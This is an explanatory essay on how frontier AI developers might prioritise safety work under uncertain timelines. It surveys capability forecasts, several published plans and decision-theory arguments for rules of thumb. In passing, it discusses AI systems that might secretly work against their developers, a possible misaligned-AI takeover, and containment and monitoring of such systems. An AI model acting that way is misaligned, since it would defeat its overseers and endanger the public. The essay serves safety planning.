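# How a frontier AI developer can order its safety work when timelines and risks are unclear

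## What must a frontier AI developer put in order, and why is the order unclear?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These companies also do safety work, which includes any effort to reduce harm from AI. Some of it is research, for instance into misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some is testing, such as checking before a release whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. Security staff guard the models against theft. Others advise governments on rules or explain to the public what the models can do and where they fail.

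Part of this work, usually called mitigation, deals with models that exist now. Preparation deals with risks from future models, above all from dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause or enable catastrophic harm if nobody addressed them.

All of these jobs draw on the same people, machines and managers. Few researchers can tell whether a model is hiding something, and the team testing next month's release and the team planning for models two years off both want them. Safety experiments run on the same chips that train the next model and serve paying customers. Leaders' attention is probably the scarcest of the three, because only a handful of people can delay a launch or impose security rules that slow the whole company. Hiring relieves the shortage slowly. Cotra (2026) observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people do not get ten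 times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

Starting everything at once does not help either, so somebody has to choose an order. Suppose one job needs two months of a team's full time and another needs three. If the team does the shorter job first, it finishes that job in month two and the longer one in month five. Splitting its time evenly would delay the shorter job until month four without finishing the longer one any sooner.

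### Three unknowns

To order its safety work well, a developer would want to know when a dangerous capability will arrive, how large the risk will be then, and how hard the risk is to reduce. Talk of "short timelines" tends to blur these questions, though a person can be confident about one and unsure about the others. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They give different chances that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. They also disagree about how such systems would treat people once the systems far outnumber and outthink them, and how much it matters that present systems mostly seem nice.

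Estimates of the risk depend heavily on which models they cover. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his views in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Both could be right, because Christiano was judging the successors to the models METR reviewed. The risk a developer faces may therefore grow from small to enormous in a year.

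Developers have the least evidence about how hard a risk is to reduce. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace their own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. These are informed judgments about the current state of the work, but neither indicates how many person-years would be enough. This is a serious gap for a developer ordering its work, because a grave risk that no known project would reduce has a weaker claim on staff than a smaller risk with a known fix, and the developer often can't tell which of the two it faces.

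### How wide the timelines are

There are many numerical forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution over that date. Forecasters usually quote the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. An 80% interval is more informative because it gives a range of dates, with a 10% chance that AI reaches that level before the range and a 10% chance that it does so after.

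The philosopher Toby Ord gathered many such forecasts in early 2026 for the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo, whom most people place in the short-timelines camp, then had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. By these numbers, a plan that assumed the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

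Ord's own distribution is even wider. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

The essay also cites forecasts that fall between and outside these two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly come no later than 2030. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In a set of leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval spans at least 50 years. Pooled intervals from surveys of thousands of AI researchers stretch from years to centuries, and the pooled dates moved about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023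 rounds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

Ord points out that the camps overlap considerably. The distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 all have an early peak and a long right tail, and differ mainly in how far they stretch. He argues that because well-informed people continue to disagree, everyone should hold a broad distribution and plan for both early and late arrival.

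Some of the spread in forecasts comes only from differing definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared several forecasts of that year and found that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count. The LEAP panel of experts and practised forecasters, surveyed in April and May, gave a median of 2050. Its definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that "timelines" can measure, including when a given capability arrives, when the first effects appear in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

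That last date matters most for ordering safety work because it is the closest thing to a deadline, meaning the unknown date by which a piece of work must be finished to be useful. Different pieces of work can have different deadlines. For example, a defence against theft is of little use after the files have been stolen.

### What moved the forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts had already shortened in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The jump came in November, and its largest single cause was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

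*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

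Cotra worked out that a doubling of overall progress implies larger speed-ups in the inputs to it. Capability grows with both training compute and better software. For software alone to double the overall pace, software progress has to go more than twice as fast, and she settles on a factor of 2 to 3. "AI research acceleration" means this factor, the speed-up AI gives to the software side of research and development. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

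If METR's estimate is right, a safety team at Anthropic now faces about as much progress in capabilities in one month as it used to face in two.

METR's figures surprised the AI Futures Project, which read them as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even its most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November 2026. In August Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the stage at which a company would prefer having only its AI researchers to having the world's best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues reported that by 10 November all the forecasters behind the update expected that stage in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Using various methods, they estimated dates for the superhuman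 researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, also shortened his timeline. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's findings, he cited Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He also reported that the OpenAI researchers who relied most on AI had increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer, and that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind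 of mathematics at which models now excel, because persistence and wide reading help in both and success is easy to check. Forecasters still disagree about whether research is that easy to check.

The forecasters were largely reacting to one report on one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica noted that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and thought people should have updated then. The recent record also favours faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in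 *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

Forecasters still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development. In late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

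A developer can also be unsure whether it has already reached a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra, reading METR's report, thought it had already done so. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold at the time.

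### Expected value, rules of thumb and four projects

One way to choose under this much doubt is to calculate each action's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If a project is worth 10 when it is ready in time and nothing when it is late, and it has a 30% chance of being ready in time, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

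The other way is to follow a heuristic, a rule of thumb that deliberately ignores some of the available information. One example is "Repair faults in models that people already use before starting anything new." This rule ignores how long the repair takes and what else the team could have done, and a manager can apply it without a forecast. Several writers have proposed orderings for developers based on such rules.

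A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to compare the two. One team has four projects and works on one at a time.

| Project | What the team would do | Months needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repair a fault in the current model | 2 | 2 |
| B | Develop methods for checking safety research done by AI | 6 | 9 |
| C | Protect model weights, the files that constitute a trained model, against state attackers | 24 | 32 |
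| D | Carry out and publish a study of misalignment | 3 | 5 |

A project gets its full value if the team finishes it before the deadline, and no value otherwise. The values represent harm avoided, in arbitrary units, so they already include a guess at how large each risk is and how much the work would reduce it. Real developers aren't given these values. The example doesn't specify the deadline. All four projects together take 35 months, so any order would do if the deadline were later than that. With an earlier deadline, the main difficulty is C, which has by far the longest lead time (the time between starting a piece of work and its being ready for use). If the team starts with C, it finishes nothing else for two years, but leaving C until last means its weights have no protection until month 35.

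## Which orderings have been proposed for a developer?

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer in January 2025, is the most complete public proposal. Clymer wrote the plan for Magma, a hypothetical AI developer whose name Cotra and the strategist Holden Karnofsky had already used. He called it an informal summary of a worldview, closer to a playbook than to the safety policies that companies publish, and did not intend anyone to enforce it.

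Magma's only aim is to reduce extreme risks. Clymer uses this term for catastrophes on the scale of a takeover, in which AI systems, or people using them, strip democratic governments of power. Lesser harms matter to Magma only indirectly, for example because they could damage its reputation.

Clymer also assumes that Magma is within a few months of the best models in the world in early 2025, that AI will be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that better software alone could then produce vastly superhuman AI within another year. In this scenario, Magma doesn't know how hard it is to make such systems safe, which weakens the case for relying entirely on an immediate halt.

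The rules depend heavily on these assumptions. A company would have to change them if it also worried about everyday harm to its users, or if it shared Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. The assumption about time has held up well so far, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Clymer's three rules

In Clymer's account, Magma can adjust how fast it advances its models, how it divides its safety work between preparation and mitigation, and the mix of safety work it does. Clymer sorts this work into four kinds: keeping dangerous AI from spreading, making safety cheaper for other developers, persuading governments and companies to act, and hardening the world against unsafe AI.

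Clymer gives a rule for each choice. The rules apply until AI research has accelerated more than about threefold, with the AI systems of 2024 as the baseline. He guessed that a threefold acceleration would make AI progress as a whole perhaps 1.5 times faster.

1. **Speed:** advance the models at close to full speed, and let safety work slow them by no more than about 5%. Clymer's reason is that models in this period are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, while better ones bring the company labour, evidence, money and influence sooner.
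2. **Preparation:** spend most safety resources on future models, because the extreme risks from present ones are probably small by comparison.
3. **Mix:** devote most of the preparation to raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to draw safety research from AI systems, and preparing extreme security, because these benefit most from an early start for what they cost.

Clymer finds it harder to write rules for the time after threefold acceleration. He expects Magma to end up in one of three situations: AI systems replace its researchers, the leading developers agree to a pause of more than about four months, or Magma deliberately lets its rivals overtake it. In an appendix, he suggests choosing the pause whenever it is plausible. If it isn't, he suggests that a company among the leaders automate its research, and that a company about to fall decisively behind give up the race and put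 much more of its resources into safety while it still has some influence. He holds these last two suggestions especially weakly.

### How Clymer ranks safety work

To choose the mix, Clymer went through a long list of possible measures and judged each on three scales:

- how much safety it buys for its cost
- how far other developers could use it too
- how much it gains from an early start

The second scale exists because Magma is only one of several companies that could cause a catastrophe. For instance, a thief who wants a powerful model can steal it from the developer with the weakest security, so a security measure that only Magma can use does not protect the easier targets.

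The third scale moves some worthwhile projects down the list, which is why using AI to defend the world against dangerous AI ranks low. Clymer expects such a defence to need systems about as strong as the attackers, and systems that strong could do much of the preparation themselves.

Clymer ranked three groups of measures highest and labelled them P0, P1 and P2. P0 is raising awareness, which includes publishing investigations of misalignment and telling the public plainly what superhuman AI could do. P1 is preparing to get safety research from AI. Magma would improve its methods for overseeing and containing AI systems that may not share its goals, and for testing whether those methods work. P2 is extreme security. Magma would research protections for later models and ask governments for help, since Clymer's contacts told him that a company could not reach this level of security alone.

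He described his scores as "weakly held views" and the threefold figure as "fairly arbitrary", chosen to have something concrete. The ranking is one informed person's judgment, so a developer can keep the three scales and fill in its own scores.

In the four-project example from the previous section, the study of misalignment (D) belongs to P0 in Clymer's ranking, the methods for checking AI safety research (B) to P1, and protection against state attackers (C) to P2. Repairing the current model (A) is mitigation. If the one team took the projects in that order, it would finish D in month 3, B in month 9, C in month 33 and A in month 35. C would be ready just within Clymer's three years, but that is his latest date for automation. If automation came after two years, the weights would still be unprotected. A real developer has many teams and can work on all three priorities at once, so Clymer's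 labels are a better guide to which project gets the next researcher than to which to finish first.

### Ordering by stage or by readiness

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), published four months before Clymer's proposal, orders the work by stage of capability. Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote the list as his own opinion and expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He organizes these stages around the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defines roughly as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research.

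Bowman's first stage, preparation, lasts until that point and has 19 goals, ranging from security and tests for dangerous capabilities to early thinking about the welfare of AI systems. The second stage, in which AI systems "do our homework", has six goals, including a way to align systems far more capable than people. The third stage begins when models are broadly superhuman and has no goals. Bowman thinks that by then a developer that hasn't solved the main problems is unlikely to recover from a major error, and that AI systems would do any remaining research better than its staff.

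The principle is to finish in each stage what the next one will require. Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with higher levels for more dangerous models. Bowman wanted good tests for ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3, because a test takes many attempts to get right. The company's security should also improve with each level, withstanding all but the most sophisticated attacks by states at ASL-4 and those as well at ASL-5.

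This ordering shows when each goal is due but gives much less guidance on which of the 19 to start first. Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the first stage, within potentially demanding safety limits. He would also judge technical projects by how likely they are to contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

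Each goal also has to be assigned to the right stage. In the first comment under the post, a reader argued that a developer needs security against the best-resourced states at ASL-4, one stage earlier than Bowman had put it, because by then AI might be speeding up capabilities research more than fivefold and states would badly want to steal it. In the example, that would make C urgent much sooner. Bowman acknowledged that he was assuming risk and capability would rise together fairly predictably, and said he took the goals more seriously than their division into stages.

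In a 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Bowman was less hopeful about one of the goals, judging it unlikely that researchers would understand alignment well enough in time. He put more weight on repeatedly catching and correcting misalignment. *What's the short timeline plan* called his original checklist insufficient for the stakes, though it acknowledged that he had not meant it as an extensive plan.

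In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave priority to measures that a developer could apply quickly if it suddenly had to, which they called an "anytime" approach. They were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. In practice, their approach favours measures that fit the way companies already build models, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or having another system monitor its actions. They accepted some rough edges because methods with stronger theoretical guarantees, though possibly better, might not be ready in time.

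"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new kinds of risk from superintelligence to future work. It also excludes harms that no single company could stop by changing its own behaviour, and accidents in which the AI doesn't know it is causing harm. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering can largely prevent such accidents.

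Shah and colleagues can postpone the more distant risks because they assume that AI will improve without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, though progress may still be very fast in calendar time. Without large jumps, a developer can test its protections on each generation of models and plan only for the next few. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* objects that this approach also depends heavily on other conditions: someone must correctly recognise the dangerous level of capability, the tests must reveal it, and enough time must remain to develop the protections.

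Clymer and the DeepMind researchers both start from short timelines, but their principles can conflict. Clymer's third scale favors work that must begin early, while the DeepMind researchers' "anytime" approach favors work that a company can finish at short notice. A two-year project such as C ranks high on Clymer's scale and low under the "anytime" approach. The DeepMind researchers do want strong security for model weights, so they and Clymer differ more in their reasoning than in the measures they recommend. The difference would matter most to a company with too few security engineers to do both kinds of work.

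### Ordering by what leaders are willing to give up

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted plans by political will, meaning how much companies and governments are prepared to sacrifice to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. His plans range from A, for the most political will, to D, for very little.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the most favourable case. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this course but do not predict it. With ten extra years, a developer could finish projects that would be hopeless under Clymer's assumptions.

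Plan C is closer to Magma's position. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a rough roadmap for it, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The plan is largely about when to use this limited lead.

The company goes through four phases:

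1. **Preparation** lasts until AI speeds up research labour about threefold. Until then the systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when AI systems could cause serious harm by secretly working against their developers, and when they have also become very useful for safety work. The company tries to contain them and get as much of that work out of them as it can.
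3. **The pause** uses up most of the lead. By default it starts when AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, whether or not the company can trust it yet.
4. **After the handoff**, AI systems make the strategic decisions and develop their own successors.

Especially in the middle two phases, the company also uses its AI to gain time, for example by improving the technology countries would need to verify an agreement.

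Greenblatt and Larsen seem to have chosen the same threefold threshold as Clymer, but they apply it to labour, while Clymer applies it to software research as a whole. In Cotra's simple model, a threefold gain in labour corresponds to only about a 1.7-fold gain in software research, and a threefold gain in software research requires a ninefold gain in labour. By her estimates for October 2026, Anthropic has already passed the roadmap's preparation phase and is approaching the end of the period that Clymer's rules cover.

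According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the two authors consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They also expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan requires.

The order changes again in Plan D, where there is less will to address risks and the leading company may keep training stronger models whatever its safety team thinks. *Ten people on the inside*, an earlier essay from Redwood Research, suggests that researchers in this situation should develop techniques that a company could apply on a low budget. A careful company that has fallen behind might do best to produce safety research that the leader could adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce risks from its own models. At an irresponsible company that is one of several near the lead, safety staff should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there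 and leave research for the common good to colleagues elsewhere.

Under these recommendations, a company's priorities depend on its leaders' willingness to act on safety as well as on the timeline. This is awkward for leaders, who would have to judge their own resolve, but a safety team can use the idea directly. For example, a project that only helps if the chief executive later agrees to a six-month pause is worth less at a company where that agreement is unlikely.

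### Dated goals at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone furthest in putting dates on its priorities. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a roadmap with concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that many of these goals need several departments to work together, and that a public deadline is a "forcing function" that makes them do so. The roadmap therefore favours work that would stall without such pressure. In May, Anthropic declined to set a new goal on data retention, partly because it thought other internal processes would advance that work.

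As of 19 October 2026 the roadmap had five open goals:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate attacks by misusers automatically, starting with cyberattacks | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
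| Publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the security improvements, which are meant to protect the models from theft and tampering, are not due until the middle of that year. If automation comes in early 2027, the models will need this protection several months before Anthropic plans to have most of it in place.

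According to the record of changes, Anthropic had to choose between two kinds of security work when it could not do both at full speed. In February it planned ambitious "moonshot" projects, including a small-scale imitation of a research environment under extreme security. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase of that work from 15 May to 30 September and shifted the staff to general hardening, where it expected larger safety benefits. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. Clymer's ranking favours the kind of forward-looking research that Anthropic put off. The delay was short, and by October the company reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

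Anthropic's *Previous goals* reports that other goals went better or worse than planned. In February the company had only "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build an internal method for getting around its own safeguards that worked as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. It finished in early October. In all 24 comparisons involving biological weapons, the automated system equalled or beat the best human attempt, and it took one or two days where the outside competition had taken weeks to months. Anthropic also checked training data against the principles it wants its models to follow, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

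Anthropic then retired the wider alignment goal that effort belonged to, and said it was still considering which goals would help most. The roadmap therefore has no dated goal for alignment research now, though the company still does a great deal of it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside assessment of the policy and of an earlier version of the roadmap, describes that version as mostly very high-level, with nothing in it likely to constrain the company much.

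OpenAI's closest equivalent is a general company plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). It lists OpenAI's three main goals as an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone. Altman and Pachocki expected in June that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They also believe that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, so the automated researcher is a safety project as well as a commercial one. However, they give no dates for safety work that should be finished before the automated researcher arrives.

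### Where the proposals agree

Nearly everyone here expects AI systems to do an important part of the safety research, and most want the developer to prepare for that before it happens. They also agree that a company can't wait for clear evidence of danger before it starts, although the DeepMind team would postpone the most speculative risks. Most of the proposals include strong protection for model weights, but they differ on how soon a developer needs the highest level. Only Clymer puts public awareness first.

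This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because the proposals come from a small group of people who read and borrow from one another. For example, Clymer took part of his thinking about giving up the race from Greenblatt, and Bowman credits most of his ideas to people outside Anthropic. The proposals could easily share mistakes, especially about how much safety research AI will be able to do.

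| Proposal | What decides the order | Safety research by AI | Security | Assumption about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Value for cost, use to other developers, gain from an early start | Second priority in preparation | Third priority in preparation | AI research automated by early 2028 at the latest |
| Bowman | Stage of capability | Does much of the work in the second stage | Rises with each stage | Human-level AI probably this decade, superhuman AI months or years later |
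| Shah and colleagues | How quickly a developer could apply a measure | Takes on more tasks if progress accelerates | Part of the defence against misuse | Powerful AI plausible by 2030, without large jumps in capability |
| Plan C in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* | How much of its lead the company will spend | Central from the second phase | Affects when to slow down | A lead of 1 to 12 months |
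| Anthropic | Dated goals that need company-wide effort | AI investigates attacks and monitors development | General hardening by July 2027 | Automation of large research teams plausible from early 2027 |
| Altman and Pachocki | Three company goals, including an automated researcher | Necessary for enough progress on alignment | No stated place | AI may do a significant fraction of research by March 2028 |

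## Why use rules of thumb instead of calculating expected value?

Neither Clymer nor Anthropic set priorities by calculating the expected value of every possible order of work. Their methods are shortcuts by the standards of textbook decision theory. People might expect a company with billions of dollars and very capable AI systems to do better, but whether it can depends partly on how much information the full calculation needs.

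### What the calculation needs

One team can do the four projects from the earlier example in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The value of each order depends on when a dangerous capability arrives, how large the risk is then, which projects succeed and what rival developers do. A crude model might include five possible arrival periods, three levels of risk, success or failure for each project, and rivals who speed up, carry on or slow down, which makes 5 × 3 × 16 × 3 = 720 scenarios. To calculate expected value, the company would need a probability for each scenario and a value for each order in each scenario, which comes to 24 × 720 = 17,280 values.

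The unknowns aren't independent. When rivals speed up, dangerous capabilities probably arrive sooner and everyone has less time to reduce the risk. The company therefore has to estimate a joint probability for each of the 720 combinations, whereas 12 probabilities would be enough if the unknowns were independent. The order of work can also change these probabilities. For example, rivals might slow down if the company publishes its misalignment study (D) early. Strictly, then, each of the 24 orders needs its own set of 720 probabilities, and with 20 projects there would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

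Nobody fills in such a table. Analysts instead merge scenarios, assume independence where it looks harmless, and drop unlikely branches. Each of these steps ignores available information, so any calculation a company could finish is already partly a rule of thumb.

Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, recall that Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a foundation of modern expected-utility theory, limited the theory to "small worlds". His examples of problems outside them were planning a picnic, where nobody can list everything that might happen, and chess, where a best sequence of moves exists but no person or machine can find it. Ordering safety work has both difficulties, because someone may think of a better project next month and the possible orders soon become too numerous to compare.

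This rules out the complete calculation, but a rough one might still work better than a simple rule. Advocates of simple rules therefore have to show that the rough calculation takes too much time and effort or is wrong too often.

### The cost of deciding

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning they look for a good enough option instead of the best one. In the procedure that *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes, someone looking at houses one after another sets an aspiration level, takes the first house that meets it and stops searching.

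A safety team could do the same with projects. Suppose it wants at least 1.5 units of value per month of work. It looks at the repair (A), which offers 1, and rejects it. Then it looks at the methods for checking AI safety research (B), which offer 1.5, and starts on those. It never finds out that D offers about 1.7, but it saves the time it would have spent assessing C and D.

The time a rule of thumb saves can be worth more than the better choice that analysis might produce. With a deadline nine months away, the team can finish projects B and D, which together take exactly nine months and yield 14 units. If it spends the first month on analysis, the most it can achieve in the remaining eight is A and B, which yield 11. The month of analysis loses 3 units, more than project A is worth. The analysis would still have been worthwhile if the team would otherwise have started on C, the two-year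 security project, and finished nothing in time.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), the philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen give a more general defence of simple rules, based on the time that calculation takes. They start from a puzzle about everyday life. Getting up early rather than sleeping in could conceivably affect the distant future, and because so many people may live then, those effects could outweigh everything else about the choice. Yet nobody can predict them, and modelling them properly would take years, while the choice has to be made that morning.

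Their solution separates a rational choice (substantive rationality) from a rational way of choosing (procedural rationality), a distinction they take from Simon. They describe an investor, Frank, who buys the shares his evidence favours, but because mysterious voices told him to. Frank made the right choice in an irrational way. Conversely, a sensible procedure can sometimes lead to the second-best option.

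Thorstad and Mogensen defend the distinction by arguing that it can be rational to adopt an irrational procedure. They use a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily mad, it would be rational to do so, because threats don't work on someone who can't respond to them. His thinking while mad would still be irrational.

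A manager at an AI developer who follows a good rule has not necessarily made a mistake if a perfect calculation would have ranked another project slightly higher. How carefully the manager should compare projects depends on the time and money this would take, how predictable the projects' effects are, and how much is at stake.

Defenders of expected value can accept all of this by including the time and effort of deliberation in the calculation. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that this argument still treats simple rules as second best. It assumes that more calculation would always be better if time were unlimited and information took no effort to get, which they think is false.

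### Errors in the estimates

Suppose a forecaster fits a formula to a sample of past cases and uses it to predict new ones. The formula's *bias* is the gap between the truth and the average prediction it would give across many possible samples. Its *variance* measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. For squared errors, the average error is

bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is randomness that no formula could predict.

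Suppose a project's true value is 10. One method of estimating it is right on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 4, so its average squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. A cruder method's estimates are 2 too low on average but have a standard deviation of only 1, so its average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, which is much lower despite the bias.

Adding information to a formula usually lowers its bias and raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting curves of varying flexibility to 30-day samples of London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sample more closely, but a fairly simple curve predicted other days best, because the more flexible ones also followed chance ups and downs in the sample. In a made-up example where the true temperature curve was known, a curve too simple to match it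 predicted better than a very flexible one that could have matched it exactly.

Tallying and take-the-best are two simple rules for choosing between options. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight. *Take-the-best* goes through the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid (the one most often right when it distinguishes between two options). It decides by the first cue on which the options differ and ignores the rest.

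Gigerenzer and Brighton report a test of both rules on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues like writing scores. The researchers compared the rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the best weight for every cue. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half.

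Regression fit the known data best, but the two simple rules, tallying and take-the-best, were more accurate on new data on average. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues on average, while tallying and regression each used 7.7. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

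Early studies suggested that tallying wins under three conditions:

- The cues explain half or less of the variation in the outcome.
- There are ten or fewer cases per cue to learn from.
- The cues are correlated with one another.

When there are few cases to learn from, estimates of the best weights for the cues are mostly noise. When the cues overlap, slightly wrong weights also do little harm. But simple rules can do worse than more complex ones. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, a simple rule called take-the-best had no bias but still did worse than a more elaborate version that accounted for how the cues depend on one another.

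Ordering safety projects seems to meet at least the first two conditions, because outcomes are hard to predict and few comparable projects have known results. A company could tally Clymer's three scales by giving a project one point for each scale on which it does well. It would need to know only that more value for cost, more use to other developers and more gain from an early start are all good. To use take-the-best, the company would also have to know which scale is the most valid, and it would need past outcomes to find out.

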